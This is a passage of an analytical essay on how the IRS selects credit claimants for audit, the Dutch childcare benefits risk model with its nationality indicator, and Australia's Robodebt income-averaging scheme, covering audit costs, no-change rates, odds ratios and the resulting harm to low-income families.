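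However, the same change doesn't reliably narrow the racial gap. It widened the gap when Elzayn and colleagues targeted overclaimed credits, and lowered the audit rate of Black claimants relative to others only when the researchers targeted total underreporting.

The high audit rates among the poorest in 2014 seem to stem from the IRS's treatment of the credit. When Black and colleagues removed credit claimants with little business income from the 2014 figures, the spike at the bottom of the income scale essentially disappeared. One reason for that treatment may be that these audits cost little. The evidence doesn't show that a flexible classifier caused the high rates, and the linear model, which is closest to the IRS's historical method, did not produce them.

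### The cost of an audit

Elzayn and colleagues estimated that auditing a credit claimant cost an average of $369.70 if the claimant had substantial business income (gross receipts above $25,000) and $23.09 otherwise. They multiplied the time examiners logged by the examiners' pay, leaving out overheads, appeals and court cases. An examiner can ask by letter for proof that a child lived with the claimant, but checking a business tends to take more hours and a more experienced examiner.

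Adding these costs to the two invented returns gives two further ways to rank them.

| | Claims a nephew | Runs a cash business |
|---|---|---|
| Expected error | $1,200 | $6,000 |
| Cost of audit | $23.09 | $369.70 |
| Expected error minus cost | $1,177 | $5,630 |
| Expected error per dollar of cost | $52 | $16 |

The business owner ranks well ahead when the cost of each audit is subtracted from the average amount it finds, but dividing by the cost puts the other claimant on top. Dividing is the right method for an agency that wants to find as much as possible on a fixed budget. For the price of one business audit, the IRS could audit 16 people like the other claimant and find $19,200 on average instead of $6,000. Subtracting makes more sense if the agency can do only a fixed number of audits, or if it can get more funding for any audit that finds more than it costs.

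Elzayn and colleagues estimate that switching from overclaimed credits to total underreporting would raise the share of audited claimants with substantial business income from 3% to 93%. At the costs above, the average audit would then cost about $345 instead of $33. Spending the extra $312 would uncover roughly $4,200 more in underreported tax, but the tax found per dollar spent would fall from about $178 to $29. Whether a manager would favor the change therefore depends on whether they are judged on net revenue or return on investment.

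When Elzayn and colleagues subtracted audit costs from the expected amounts, the racial pattern in their simulations hardly changed. They also ran simulations that kept the share of audits that go to businesses at its actual level, in case the IRS could not quickly find enough skilled examiners. Targeting total underreporting still produced a smaller racial gap than the IRS's actual selection.

Black and colleagues replaced the limit on the number of audits with a budget of $125 million, their estimate of what the IRS spent on examiners' time in an average year. They then ranked taxpayers by predicted return per dollar of audit cost. Audits in the top tenth of incomes cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest ones, and the ranking selected lower-income people almost exclusively, whichever model supplied the predictions. With the regression model's predictions, audits chosen this way found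 $21.1 billion, compared with $2.2 billion when the same budget was spent in order of predicted amount.

Those totals probably exaggerate the case for auditing the poor. The amounts come from the random audits, while the costs come from ordinary audits, many of which are letters about one or two items. A $23 audit would not find everything that a thorough one finds. Elzayn and colleagues also calculated costs from the hours spent on random audits, which came to $1,110.90 for claimants with substantial business income and $263.51 for others. This reduces the ratio between the two costs from 16 to about 4. At these costs, the invented business owner would rank first again, with $5.40 per dollar spent against $4.55.

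Auditing poorer people is also cheap partly because, as Black and colleagues point out, the IRS chose to do it by letter and to treat silence as noncompliance, which saves examiners' time. Their cost figures also leave out the burden on the taxpayer, such as months without a refund that was meant for rent.

Documentary evidence indicates that return on staff time influences the IRS's plans. According to GAO, the division that audits refundable credits uses a planning tool to decide how many audits of each type to conduct. In recent years staff have set the tool to maximise the dollars that audits protect or assess, within limits such as available staff hours. This favours the types of case that yield the most dollars per staff hour. However, officials told GAO that different settings tend to produce similar plans. The tool's setting also does not explain how the IRS divides its staff between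 this division and those that audit the rich.

### When nobody answers the letter

The no-change rate is the share of audits that find nothing to correct. The IRS wants a low rate because it suggests that examiners are auditing few people who filed correctly, which officials regard as a form of fairness. The rate is one of the planning tool's four objectives, alongside dollars, the time an audit takes and the share of people who respond. It is also the main performance measure for the Dependent Database, which selects most of these audits. Like a classifier, the no-change rate rewards finding an error of any size. The claimant with the nephew has a 20% chance of a no-change audit, compared with 70% for the business owner.

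The IRS can count an audit as a "change" without establishing that the return was wrong. If a claimant does not reply, or sends documents that the examiner considers insufficient, the IRS closes the case as a default audit and keeps the disputed part of any refund it has not yet paid. GAO found that the IRS counts these cases as changes, which lowers the no-change rate. Between 2017 and 2022, the IRS closed 25% to 36% of Dependent Database audits because the taxpayer did not respond.

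IRS officials acknowledged to GAO that some of those people were probably entitled to the credit. They also said their own research had found Black taxpayers less likely to reply than others. According to GAO, people on low incomes may struggle to reply for reasons including frequent moves, limited English and having no bank account to help prove their income.

Planning from past results can then steer audits towards people who don't reply. Suppose the IRS audits 1,000 returns of each of two types, and half of each type contain errors. People who reply can prove their case if they are right, but the IRS changes the return by default if they don't reply. In the first type, 40% don't reply, so the IRS records 400 default changes and another 300 among the 600 who reply. That leaves a no-change rate of 30%. In the second type, only 10% don't reply, so there are 100 default changes and 450 others,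 and the no-change rate is 45%. A planner who wants a low no-change rate will schedule more audits of the first type next year, although those returns are no more likely to be wrong. If the first type includes more Black claimants, the IRS will also audit more Black claimants.

GAO says this "could" happen but does not show that it has. IRS officials offered some evidence against it. They said that past research had not found large numbers of eligible people among those who didn't reply, and that counting silence as noncompliance overstated error rates to a similar degree for Black taxpayers and others. If the second finding holds, the effect on the racial gap may be small. GAO gives no figures for either finding, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is.

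GAO recommended that the IRS calculate the no-change rate in three ways: with all audits, without default audits, and without only the audits where nobody replied. In the invented example, leaving out the people who did not reply gives a rate of 50% for both types, which shows they are equally accurate. In real audits, people who know that their claim is wrong may be less likely to reply, so those who do reply may not be a fair sample, which is another form of selective labels.

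Measuring dollars instead of how often audits change a return would not remove the problem, because a refund withheld from someone who never replied presumably counts as revenue protected. Elzayn and colleagues note that the cheapest mail audits are those in which the IRS disallows a credit because nobody responds. A manager could therefore improve the no-change rate, dollars and cost by auditing people who are unlikely to reply.

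### Changes since 2023

In 2024 the IRS replaced the 2009 scoring model in its Dependent Database. GAO had found that the old model could give one return a lower risk score than another even though the first triggered all the same warning rules and more. In a pilot, the new model chose largely different returns and had a lower no-change rate. But it also selected a high share of default audits, so unanswered letters may account for part of the apparent improvement.

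The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, reviewed the changes in May 2025. Its report, *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), describes two more machine learning models that the IRS planned to test. The first would be an alternative to the Dependent Database for finding people who do not qualify for credits, and would replace its rules about children's residency and relationships. The second, which the IRS began testing in August 2024, selects credit claimants whose business expenses look wrong. It is meant to explore Elzayn and colleagues' finding about total underreporting, but covers only part of what they proposed, because the audits are done by mail and concern claimed expenses rather than hidden income.

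The IRS also cut audits of people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit. The division responsible for most credit audits started 183,607 of these in the 2023 fiscal year and 86,521 in 2024, a fall of 53%. Its other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107, so its total barely changed. Fewer audits of claimants should reduce the racial gap in percentage points, but not necessarily the ratio. If the IRS halved the audit rate of every group of claimants, Black claimants would still face about three times the rate of other claimants. The effect on the overall gap also depends on whom the division audits instead, and TIGTA gives no racial breakdown of the added audits.

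Audits of the rich were due to increase at the same time. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), summarising another TIGTA report, says planned audits of people with incomes above $400,000 were nearly 2.5 times the average for 2019 to 2023.

TIGTA found that the IRS had set no goals for reducing audit disparities "by race or any other attribute". The agency planned to estimate the race of audited taxpayers once most of the audits had closed and compare the results with the disparities in earlier studies, but it had not decided how to use the findings. The IRS considered dollars assessed, revenue protected and the no-change rate when evaluating audits. Managers told TIGTA that they aimed to select people solely on their risk of noncompliance, which does not specify whether risk means the chance of an error, its size or its type. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every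 year, which would reveal a disparity but does not commit the agency to reducing it.

The IRS accepted all six of GAO's 2024 recommendations, but GAO lists them all as open. The IRS last updated GAO in January 2025, when it planned to present the three no-change rates at an internal review that June. It also said it had begun considering revenue protected when it reviewed the Dependent Database's rules, and GAO was waiting for documents to confirm this.

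Staff losses have since made these plans harder to carry out. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the IRS's research unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI between January and May 2025, about a tenth of its staff. That unit estimates taxpayers' race, so the losses may also affect the monitoring the IRS promised. The team that oversees the IRS's use of AI lost more than three-quarters of its staff. Congress has also cut or blocked about two-thirds of the extra funding it gave the IRS in 2022, which makes expensive audits of high earners harder to afford.

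One official told GAO that the IRS might not deploy a model for prioritising returns because there may be nobody to conduct the audits. Officials also warned that fewer audits would mean fewer results for training new models or updating old ones, for example after a change in tax law alters how people file.

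## The Dutch childcare benefits risk model

Unlike the IRS, which does not use race to choose returns for audit, the Dutch tax authority used citizenship to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff would check. Its model is the best-known part of a scandal in which, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. But the model was only one part of the system, and the other parts had different aims.

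The benefit covers part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study, from 33.3% for high-income families up to 96% for low-income ones. About 583,000 households were receiving it in 2020. Toeslagen, the tax authority's benefits division, pays it in advance, usually before anyone has checked the application, and calculates the final amount after the year ends. Parents who received too much must repay the excess, so a mistake in an application can leave them in debt.

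### How an application came to be checked

The fullest official account of the model is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch privacy regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Toeslagen began using what it called the risk classification model in 2013. It trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications, and kept adding new ones. The target variable was therefore whether an application was incorrect, whether through an honest mistake or fraud. Nothing in the official description suggests that large errors counted for more than small ones. In that respect the model resembled the American classifiers that predicted whether a tax return contained an error, rather than the models that predicted the size of the error.

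The regulator's report doesn't explain how Toeslagen picked its examples or how it determined that an application was incorrect. If most of the examples came from earlier checks, the model had a selective labels problem. A case summary from the University of Antwerp says that officials' targeting of foreigners fed into the training data and biased the model. This is plausible, but the summary gives no figures from the training data to support it.

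Training produced a scorecard, which gave points for each of several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare provider. The points determined a risk score between 0 and 1. Each month the model scored all the applications, and Toeslagen passed the 100 with the highest scores to its staff for a manual check. Toeslagen also described the rule differently, saying that in principle staff checked every application that scored above 0.8 and then the highest-scoring ones below that. The first rule is a fixed quota and the second is partly a threshold, so they agree only if no more than 100 applications a month scored above 0.8.

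When the model selected an application, Toeslagen could hold back its decision and delay the payment. An official would usually ask the parent for documents and, if satisfied, release the money with any arrears. Officials knew only that the case was high-risk and could not see which indicators had produced the score. This may have encouraged some of them to keep looking until they found something.

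The University of Antwerp's summary says that parents the model flagged lost their benefit without human assessment. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that an employee reviewed the selected applications, so it did not treat the model as fully automated decision-making under European privacy law. The regulator's account is probably more reliable here, since its inspectors questioned staff and examined Toeslagen's systems.

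### Citizenship and income

One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The model treated dual nationals with a Dutch passport as Dutch and did not distinguish between other nationalities. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found the indicator in records from March 2016 to October 2018. The tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013, but the regulator could not confirm this because nobody had documented the earlier training.

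According to the regulator, the model never used dual nationality, though press reports often say that it was also a risk indicator. The confusion may come from the fact that Toeslagen kept old records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities and its fraud investigators requested them.

The director of Toeslagen said in the division's defence that being a non-citizen raised the risk score but was never enough on its own to produce a high score. Even if that is true, the effect could have been large. Suppose a scorecard selects applications with at least 100 points. Before it counts citizenship, 1 in 1,000 applications has 100 points or more, and 4 in 1,000 have 90 or more. If not being Dutch adds 10 points, the scorecard will select non-citizens four times as often as citizens whose applications are otherwise alike. It selects nobody for their citizenship alone, but three-quarters of the non-citizens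 it selects would not have been selected if they had been Dutch. The real effect is hard to estimate because a published extract from the May 2018 scorecard shows a difference of nine points between the two values of the citizenship indicator, but not the points for the other indicators.

Citizenship has some bearing on whether an application is correct, because foreigners qualify for the benefit only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully. But the indicator raised the scores of registered EU citizens and foreigners with valid residence permits, who could qualify, as much as those of people with no right to the benefit. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens pointed out that Toeslagen could have predicted entitlement more accurately by combining nationality with registration or residence status, which it never did.

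Toeslagen dropped the indicator in October 2018, after retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict incorrect applications. The tax authority said that better public information and an improved application form had reduced the number of errors. This suggests that the model's developers did use the data to decide which indicators to keep, and that at least some of the errors behind the indicator were misunderstandings that a clearer form could prevent, rather than signs of a tendency to commit fraud.

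Income was another indicator. NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service*, which summarises reporting by the Dutch outlets Trouw and RTL Nieuws, says the model gave higher risk scores to people with low incomes than to people with high ones. The tax authority acknowledged it had used income in this way since at least March 2016. Income could also have acted as a proxy for foreign descent.

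### Group investigations, the blacklist and full repayment

Toeslagen also investigated groups of parents. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team, called CAF after its Dutch initials, to look for people who organised benefit fraud, often through a childcare provider. An investigation began with a tip, for example from the police or the local health service, that a childminding agency had incomplete contracts or too many children in one place. Investigators then pulled the records of the parents involved, including their nationalities. They thought that parents who shared a nationality, a neighbourhood or family ties might be part of an organised scheme. The model did not choose these cases, according to the tax authority, but investigators sometimes looked up parents' risk scores to add to a tip. Citizenship could therefore count against a parent both when investigators looked for links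 within a group and through the risk score.

Two investigations in 2014 went well beyond the people named in the tip. In one, tax officials had found false deductions for charitable gifts on 120 to 150 tax returns sent from a single internet address linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. They suspected that someone was exploiting the Ghanaians involved. Toeslagen responded by searching for every Ghanaian national who had recently applied for a benefit, including 6,047 who had applied for childcare benefit. Its own analysis found no clear link between nationality and abuse. The tax authority told Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that it took no further action against Ghanaian applicants, but the regulator could not verify this. In the other investigation, a tip about two citizen numbers from an earlier fraud led Toeslagen to look up all 363 Bulgarians who had applied for childcare benefit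 in the second half of 2013. It judged 246 of them risky and decided to write to them.

The tax authority also kept a blacklist of people it suspected of fraud, known as FSV. This recorded suspicions but did not predict anything.

The way Toeslagen recovered money did the most damage to families' finances. The average sum reclaimed was between €27,500 and €30,000. According to Amnesty International, Toeslagen could reclaim the entire benefit if a childcare contract lacked a signature, or if a parent paid their own share of the cost late or incompletely. The University of Antwerp's summary says that the law prevented officials from reducing the sum in proportion to the error, and that the highest administrative court repeatedly upheld this reading. The court did not change its position until 2019.

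This rule was hardest on people with low incomes. Suppose two families each spend €6,000 on childcare. One has a low income and receives a benefit of 96%, or €5,760, leaving €240 to pay itself. The other has a high income and receives 33.3%, or about €2,000. Each pays the provider €50 too little. If Toeslagen reclaims the whole benefit, the poorer family owes nearly three times as much as the richer one for the same mistake.

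Parents could also lose the right to repay in instalments. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the parent owed more than €3,000, Toeslagen by default added a label of "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking whether it was deserved. Parents with that label had to repay the full sum at once. Amnesty reports that the €3,000 threshold was meant simply to speed up decisions on thousands of requests for payment plans.

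None of these rules depended on how Toeslagen had found the error. The model may account for only a minority of the cases. According to NL Times, Toeslagen used it from April 2013 to July 2020, or 88 months. At 100 applications a month, that is 8,800 manual checks, and some of them must have found nothing wrong. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims and 19,000 of them had received compensation, according to Amnesty International. Unless Toeslagen checked far more than 100 applications a month, most of these parents must have got into trouble in some other way.

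### Whether the fraud work had to pay for itself

Amnesty International, citing the report of the parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal, says that the tax authority had to show that its data-driven methods were efficient by seizing enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the methods' cost. Amnesty describes this requirement as an incentive to seize as much as possible, whether or not the accusations were accurate.

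There is thus reasonable evidence that the fraud programme as a whole had to recover its costs, but it is less clear that this requirement affected the model. The model ranked applications by how likely they were to be incorrect, not by the money at stake, and Toeslagen said the model's purpose was to prevent errors before they led to large repayments. A correction made before payment leaves nothing to recover, although a manager might still count it as a saving.

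The requirement probably mattered more when combined with the full-repayment rule. In the example above, a shortfall of €50 brings in €5,760, so an office that has to cover its costs would gain from finding even a small error by a family with a large benefit. Toeslagen had a separate selection rule for applications with both a high benefit and a high risk, which is the closest its selection methods came to targeting recoverable money. This doesn't prove that the rule was meant to recover costs, or that individual officials thought in these terms.

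### What the odds ratios mean

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the national equality body, used data on everyone who received childcare benefit in 2014 and 2018 to compare people of foreign descent with people of Dutch descent. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, published an article with the results.

| What happened to the parent | Odds ratio, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2018 |
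|---|---|---|
| Selection by the risk model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Selection for a high benefit and high risk | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| Group investigation (CAF) | 16.10 | programme ended |
| Label of intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| Place on the blacklist | 5.25 | 3.90 |

The blacklist figures are the least certain, because the Institute had to estimate the descent of everyone on the list based on those who received childcare benefit.

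The figure 8.39 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities, though the article uses wording like "8.39 times as likely". The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a model selects 20% of people of Dutch descent, their odds of selection are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 8.39 makes the odds for people of foreign descent about 2.1, which corresponds to a 68% chance. They would be 3.4 times as likely to be selected.

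Converting an odds ratio into a ratio of probabilities requires the selection rate in the comparison group. If this rate is *p*, then

ratio of probabilities = odds ratio / (1 − *p* + *p* × odds ratio)

The smaller *p* is, the closer the two ratios are. The Institute illustrates its method with a Spanish court case about domestic workers, for which full counts exist. The special social security scheme for these workers covered 366,991 women and 17,171 men, while the general scheme covered 7,770,798 women and 8,101,899 men. The odds ratio is 22.3. The special scheme covered 4.5% of the women and 0.21% of the men, so women were 21.3 times as likely to be in it.

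The article gives no such counts for the Dutch model, but the regulator's report allows a rough estimate, assuming that the Institute counted only the applications that went to staff. At 100 applications a month, staff checked about 1,200 a year, or 0.2% of the 583,000 households. The rate for people of Dutch descent must have been lower than this average, so 0.2% is an upper limit for *p*. People of foreign descent were therefore at least 8.3 times as likely to be selected in 2014, and at least 5.7 times as likely in 2018. Even if Toeslagen checked ten times as many applications, the ratios would be at least 7.3 and 5.2, so the common misreading is nearly right for this model. For group investigations, 16 times is an upper limit, since there is no comparable figure for the share of parents involved.

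These differences are very large, but they do not show how much of the gap was due to the citizenship indicator. A naturalised parent born in Turkey could count as of foreign descent in the Institute's figures, while the model treated the same parent as Dutch. Income and other indicators may have contributed. The ratios are also not adjusted for any difference in how often the two groups' applications were wrong. A sample of applications checked at random, like the one the American researchers had, would have helped to separate these explanations. The fall from 8.39 to 5.74 also does not show the effect of dropping the citizenship indicator, which remained in use for most of 2018.

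The Institute concluded that there was enough evidence to presume indirect discrimination on grounds of race. This shifted the burden of proof to the tax authority, which would have to show in each complaint that it had treated the parent equally.

### Three descriptions of the system

Toeslagen described the model as a way to find incorrect applications so that staff could correct them early. This description fits both the target variable and the way the model worked, and a parent could avoid a debt if staff corrected the application before payment. Judging how well the model found incorrect applications would require comparing the error rate among the applications it selected with the rate among applications picked at random.

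Others describe it as a model that profiled people by nationality. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found the citizenship indicator unlawful because Toeslagen did not need it, and discriminatory because it treated people differently by nationality without an objective justification. It found the use of nationality in fraud investigations unlawful and discriminatory for the same reasons, and said Toeslagen had no right to keep Dutch citizens' second nationalities on file. But it did not find that Toeslagen had processed data about race or ethnic origin. In its view, nationality alone does not reveal either, and Toeslagen did not intend to distinguish people by race and could not have foreseen that the indicator would do so.

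Amnesty International calls the model racial profiling and argues that its use of nationality shows that its designers or users believed certain nationalities were more prone to fraud. The government replied that asking whether someone is a Dutch citizen does not mean using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty rightly rejected this, because a score that depends on having Dutch nationality depends on nationality. Amnesty's claim about beliefs is harder to establish from the model, because training determined the points and later removed the nationality indicator. The group investigations are better evidence of prejudice, because officials, rather than the model, decided to search for every Ghanaian. Amnesty also reports that officials referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest".

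Neither description explains why an error could ruin a family. The best explanation is that the system recovered money from people who had little money to spare. Low income raised a parent's risk score, increased the amount they stood to lose and left them less able to pay it back. The evidence for this comes mostly from the recovery rules, so saying that the model "optimized for" taking money from poor families would be misleading, although that is a fair description of much of what happened once Toeslagen found an error.

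### The inquiries

The official investigations took years, partly because the tax authority gave inaccurate answers. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens began its investigation after a tip about dual nationality in April 2017, according to the decision in which it later imposed a fine. That July, the tax authority wrote that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The director of Toeslagen admitted in April 2019 that these statements were wrong or incomplete. Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* quotes the regulator's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, as saying the tax authority had misled it several times.

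Other bodies focused on how Toeslagen treated parents. The National Ombudsman found in 2017 that Toeslagen had been disproportionately harsh on 232 families. An advisory committee later concluded that the agency had deliberately tested the limits of enforcement and gone beyond them. In December 2020 the parliamentary committee called the treatment of parents an "unprecedented injustice", and the cabinet resigned the following month. The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it had wrongly accused.

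The tax authority eventually accepted much of the criticism. It told the regulator that it had gone too far in fighting fraud and paid too little attention to whether its methods were proportionate. The state secretary for finance endorsed the regulator's conclusions in a letter to parliament (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). The trade publication Computable reports that the regulator fined the finance minister, who was legally responsible for the data, €2.75 million.

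### The call to stop data-driven profiling

The government set up a State Commission against Discrimination and Racism (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme) in 2022, partly in response to the scandal. On 7 May 2026 the commission published an interim report, *Principes voor profilering*, which calls on the government to halt its current uses of data-driven profiling and limit their further spread. The recommendation covers far more than childcare benefit, and the commission also cites checks on student grants.

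The commission argues that the law sets too few limits on profiling, that people often don't know an agency has profiled them, and that models trained on past enforcement repeat its biases. It recommends that agencies check people at random or, where possible, check everyone. The commission says that if the government decides to keep using profiling, it must first show that its methods do not discriminate, directly or indirectly.

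According to the commission's report, agencies often cannot show that profiling adds anything. Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired the work, goes further in the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026) and says research finds random sampling at least as effective. This is unlikely to hold everywhere, since a model that predicts errors even moderately well should find more of them per check than random selection. But random checks don't depend on citizenship or income, so in the childcare case they would have removed the disparity the model created. They would not have protected a low-income parent who had forgotten a signature and happened to be picked by Toeslagen, because the full-repayment rule would still have applied.

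The commission repeated its advice in its final report in June, according to Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026). On 10 June, Beckerman asked parliament to urge the government to carry out the recommendations (*Motie van het lid Beckerman*, 2026). The government has said it will respond to the interim and final reports together.

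## Robodebt: averaged income and a savings target

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. Its main fault was how it calculated what people owed, so random checks would have done little for its victims. The scheme used no learned model. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights and treated the result as the amount the person had earned in each one. Averaged income thus served as a proxy label for fortnightly earnings that nobody had checked.

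Officials left an unusually full record of why they wanted to use averages. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, examined the whole scheme. barnoldlaw's legal blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints the overview of the commission's report, and Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reprints passages from later chapters. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved, reproduces many of the emails in which officials designed the scheme.

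### From a yearly total to a debt

The Department of Human Services paid benefits, and the Department of Social Services set the policy. Human Services had long compared the income people declared to it with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Before Robodebt, its officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year. An officer would read the file, contact the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, require the employer to supply details of each payment. Officers averaged a person's income only in limited circumstances, often after the person had agreed that the average was about right.

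Under Robodebt, the employer's figure became the starting point and the recipient had to disprove it. When the computer found a mismatch, Human Services sent a letter telling the person to go online and confirm or correct the figure. If they confirmed it, didn't respond, or couldn't explain the difference, the system spread the income evenly over the employment period the employer had reported. Many people confirmed the figure because it was their correct income for the year, and nothing on the screen warned them that the system would then average it.

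The system then used the averaged income to calculate how much benefit the person should have received each fortnight. It recorded any excess payment as a debt and could add a 10% penalty. People still on benefits had 28 days to arrange repayment before the department began deducting money from their payments. The department used debt collectors to pursue former recipients who didn't respond, and could seize their tax refunds. The system generated most of the seizure notices.

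Disproving the employer's figure could be difficult. The debts went back as far as five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed and others were unhelpful. Letters went to old addresses. Human Services deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters, because the planned savings depended on people using a website instead of dealing with staff.

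### Half a year of work

Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above A$150. One person works in a warehouse from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and earns A$2,000 a fortnight. For the next 13 fortnights this person has no income, reports this, and correctly receives the full A$500 each fortnight. Another person earns A$1,000 every fortnight all year, declares it, and correctly receives A$75 each fortnight. Both employers report the whole tax year as the period of employment.

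| | Works July to December | Works all year |
|---|---|---|
| Income for the year | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Fortnights on benefit | 13 | 26 |
| Actual income in those fortnights | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received per fortnight | A$500 | A$75 |
| Benefit allowed on averaged income | A$75 | A$75 |
| Debt before penalty | A$5,525 | A$0 |

The warehouse worker owes nothing, but the scheme demands A$425 for each of the 13 fortnights. With the penalty, the debt comes to A$6,077.50 of the A$6,500 the worker received. If the employer had reported July to December as the period of employment, the system would have assigned all the income to those months and found no debt. But employers were allowed to report the whole tax year as the period.

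For someone who declared everything correctly, the false debt is the sum of

r(average income) − r(actual income)

over the fortnights on benefit, where r is the amount by which a given income reduces the benefit. Averaging can get the total right even when pay goes up and down. If someone on benefit all year alternates between A$200 and A$600, the correct reductions are A$25 and A$225. The average income is A$400, which gives a reduction of A$125 each time, or the same A$250 over two fortnights. (The department would still have to set the fortnights in which it had paid too little against those in which it had paid too much.) The error becomes large when people claim in the fortnights when they earn least, which is when the benefit is meant to help them.

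The check that triggers a letter has a similar bias. The second worker declared A$26,000 over the year, the same as the employer reported, so the computer finds no mismatch. The warehouse worker declared nothing while on benefit, but the employer reported A$26,000. The difference looks like concealed income, although the worker earned all of it before claiming.

How irregularly a person worked determined how wrong the average could be, though none of the scheme's rules mentioned casual workers or people who move in and out of jobs. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who wrote a report for the Royal Commission, wrote in Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. A student might work full-time over the summer and claim support during term. People who had moved, had lost their payslips or could not use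 the website were the least able to correct such an error.

### The forecast

In October 2014, Human Services counted 866,857 mismatches from the three tax years up to 2012–13 that its staff had never followed up, and it had far too few staff to review them. According to an email the next month, 260,000 people had new mismatches for 2013–14, and the department could review about 30,000 of them.

Mark Withnell, the manager responsible for checking payments, told colleagues that following up the mismatches by computer would probably save nearly A$1 billion over four years. In January 2015 he drafted a brief for Scott Morrison, the new social services minister, that put the savings at A$1.2 billion. The version that reached Cabinet gave a figure of A$1.1 billion, the largest part of a budget package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

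A saving of A$1.1 billion from 866,857 reviews is an average of about A$1,270 per review, including cases with an innocent explanation. The Royal Commission thought that officers had probably already found most of the money in those years, since they had reviewed the worst files each year. That left a large number of smaller and more doubtful cases.

The department tested averaging before it proposed the scheme. In one analysis of mismatches from 2010–11, averaging produced an overpayment in 94% of cases. That figure measures how often the formula would find a debt, not how often a person owed one. Staff also noted that averaging increased debts by 13.06% across the three years. That increase might look tolerable in a budget estimate, but it is a poor guide to individual debts, some of which will be too low and others far too high.

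The forecast was also a poor estimate of what the government would collect. Jason Ryman, one of the scheme's designers, wrote that the estimated savings were "largely debt". Social Services warned that A$1.2 billion was at the upper end of the estimated overpayments and recommended a lower figure based on how much the government could realistically recover. Under the department's method, a false debt would add as much to the forecast as a true one.

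The best evidence of the scheme's effective objective is a conference call on 22 January 2015. Andrew Whitecross of Social Services told Withnell that averages could at most point to a possible problem, and only for people who had been on benefit for the whole period the employer reported, and that staff would still have to find out when the person had earned the money. Whitecross added that small discrepancies probably did not reflect misreporting and weren't worth investigating. By Whitecross's account, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission says nobody contradicted, Withnell did not dispute these points. Withnell replied that the department lacked the staff to collect the information, and that it could not reach A$1.2 billion if it left out the small discrepancies and the people on benefit for only part of the period.

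This amounts to an informal counterfactual selection. A scheme meant to find real overpayments would have left out the two groups for whom the evidence was weakest. Human Services kept them in because the forecast savings depended on including them.

### Legal advice and the missing word

Social Services doubted from the start that averaging was lawful. One of its policy advisers wrote in November 2014 that averaging did not comply with the legislation, which assesses earnings by the fortnight, and that the government could not defend the resulting debts in a tribunal. The department's lawyers advised more cautiously in December that a debt calculated by averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Social Services sent its objections to Human Services in January.

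A few hours after the call with Whitecross, Withnell sent a colleague a new draft of the proposal that mentioned neither averaging nor the need for new legislation. Social Services insisted on restoring the reference to legislation, which was still in the brief when Morrison signed it on 20 February. He agreed that the two departments should keep working on the legal changes.

According to Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, a counterpart at Human Services then said that Morrison wanted to go ahead without changing the law. On 27 February, Withnell told Social Services officials that a revised scheme would not use averages to calculate debts. That same day, staff on Withnell's instructions replaced a passage in the Cabinet proposal about spreading income evenly over a period of employment with a statement that the new approach would not change how the department assessed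 income. They also marked the proposal as needing no legislation. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

The number of planned reviews was still 866,857, and the expected savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. The Royal Commission therefore concluded that nobody closely involved could have believed that averaging had been dropped. The argument is persuasive because the department could not have carried out that many reviews, or saved that much, by returning to its old method. Scott Britton, who worked on the proposal under Withnell, told the anti-corruption investigation that averaging had always been the essence of the proposal.

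### What managers counted

In a 2015 pilot, only about 40% of the people whom Human Services wrote to made contact. The Royal Commission calculated that, at full scale, about 60% of reviews would therefore lead to debts that were probably inaccurate. Human Services did not properly evaluate the pilot before launching the full online system in September 2016. It then began sending 20,000 letters a week, about the number of reviews it used to do in a year.

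By 27 January 2017 the system had used averages to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through it. It could also count the same wages twice when it failed to recognise that two versions of an employer's name referred to the same company. A whistleblower alleged that managers did not allow staff to check the results against evidence that people had already supplied.

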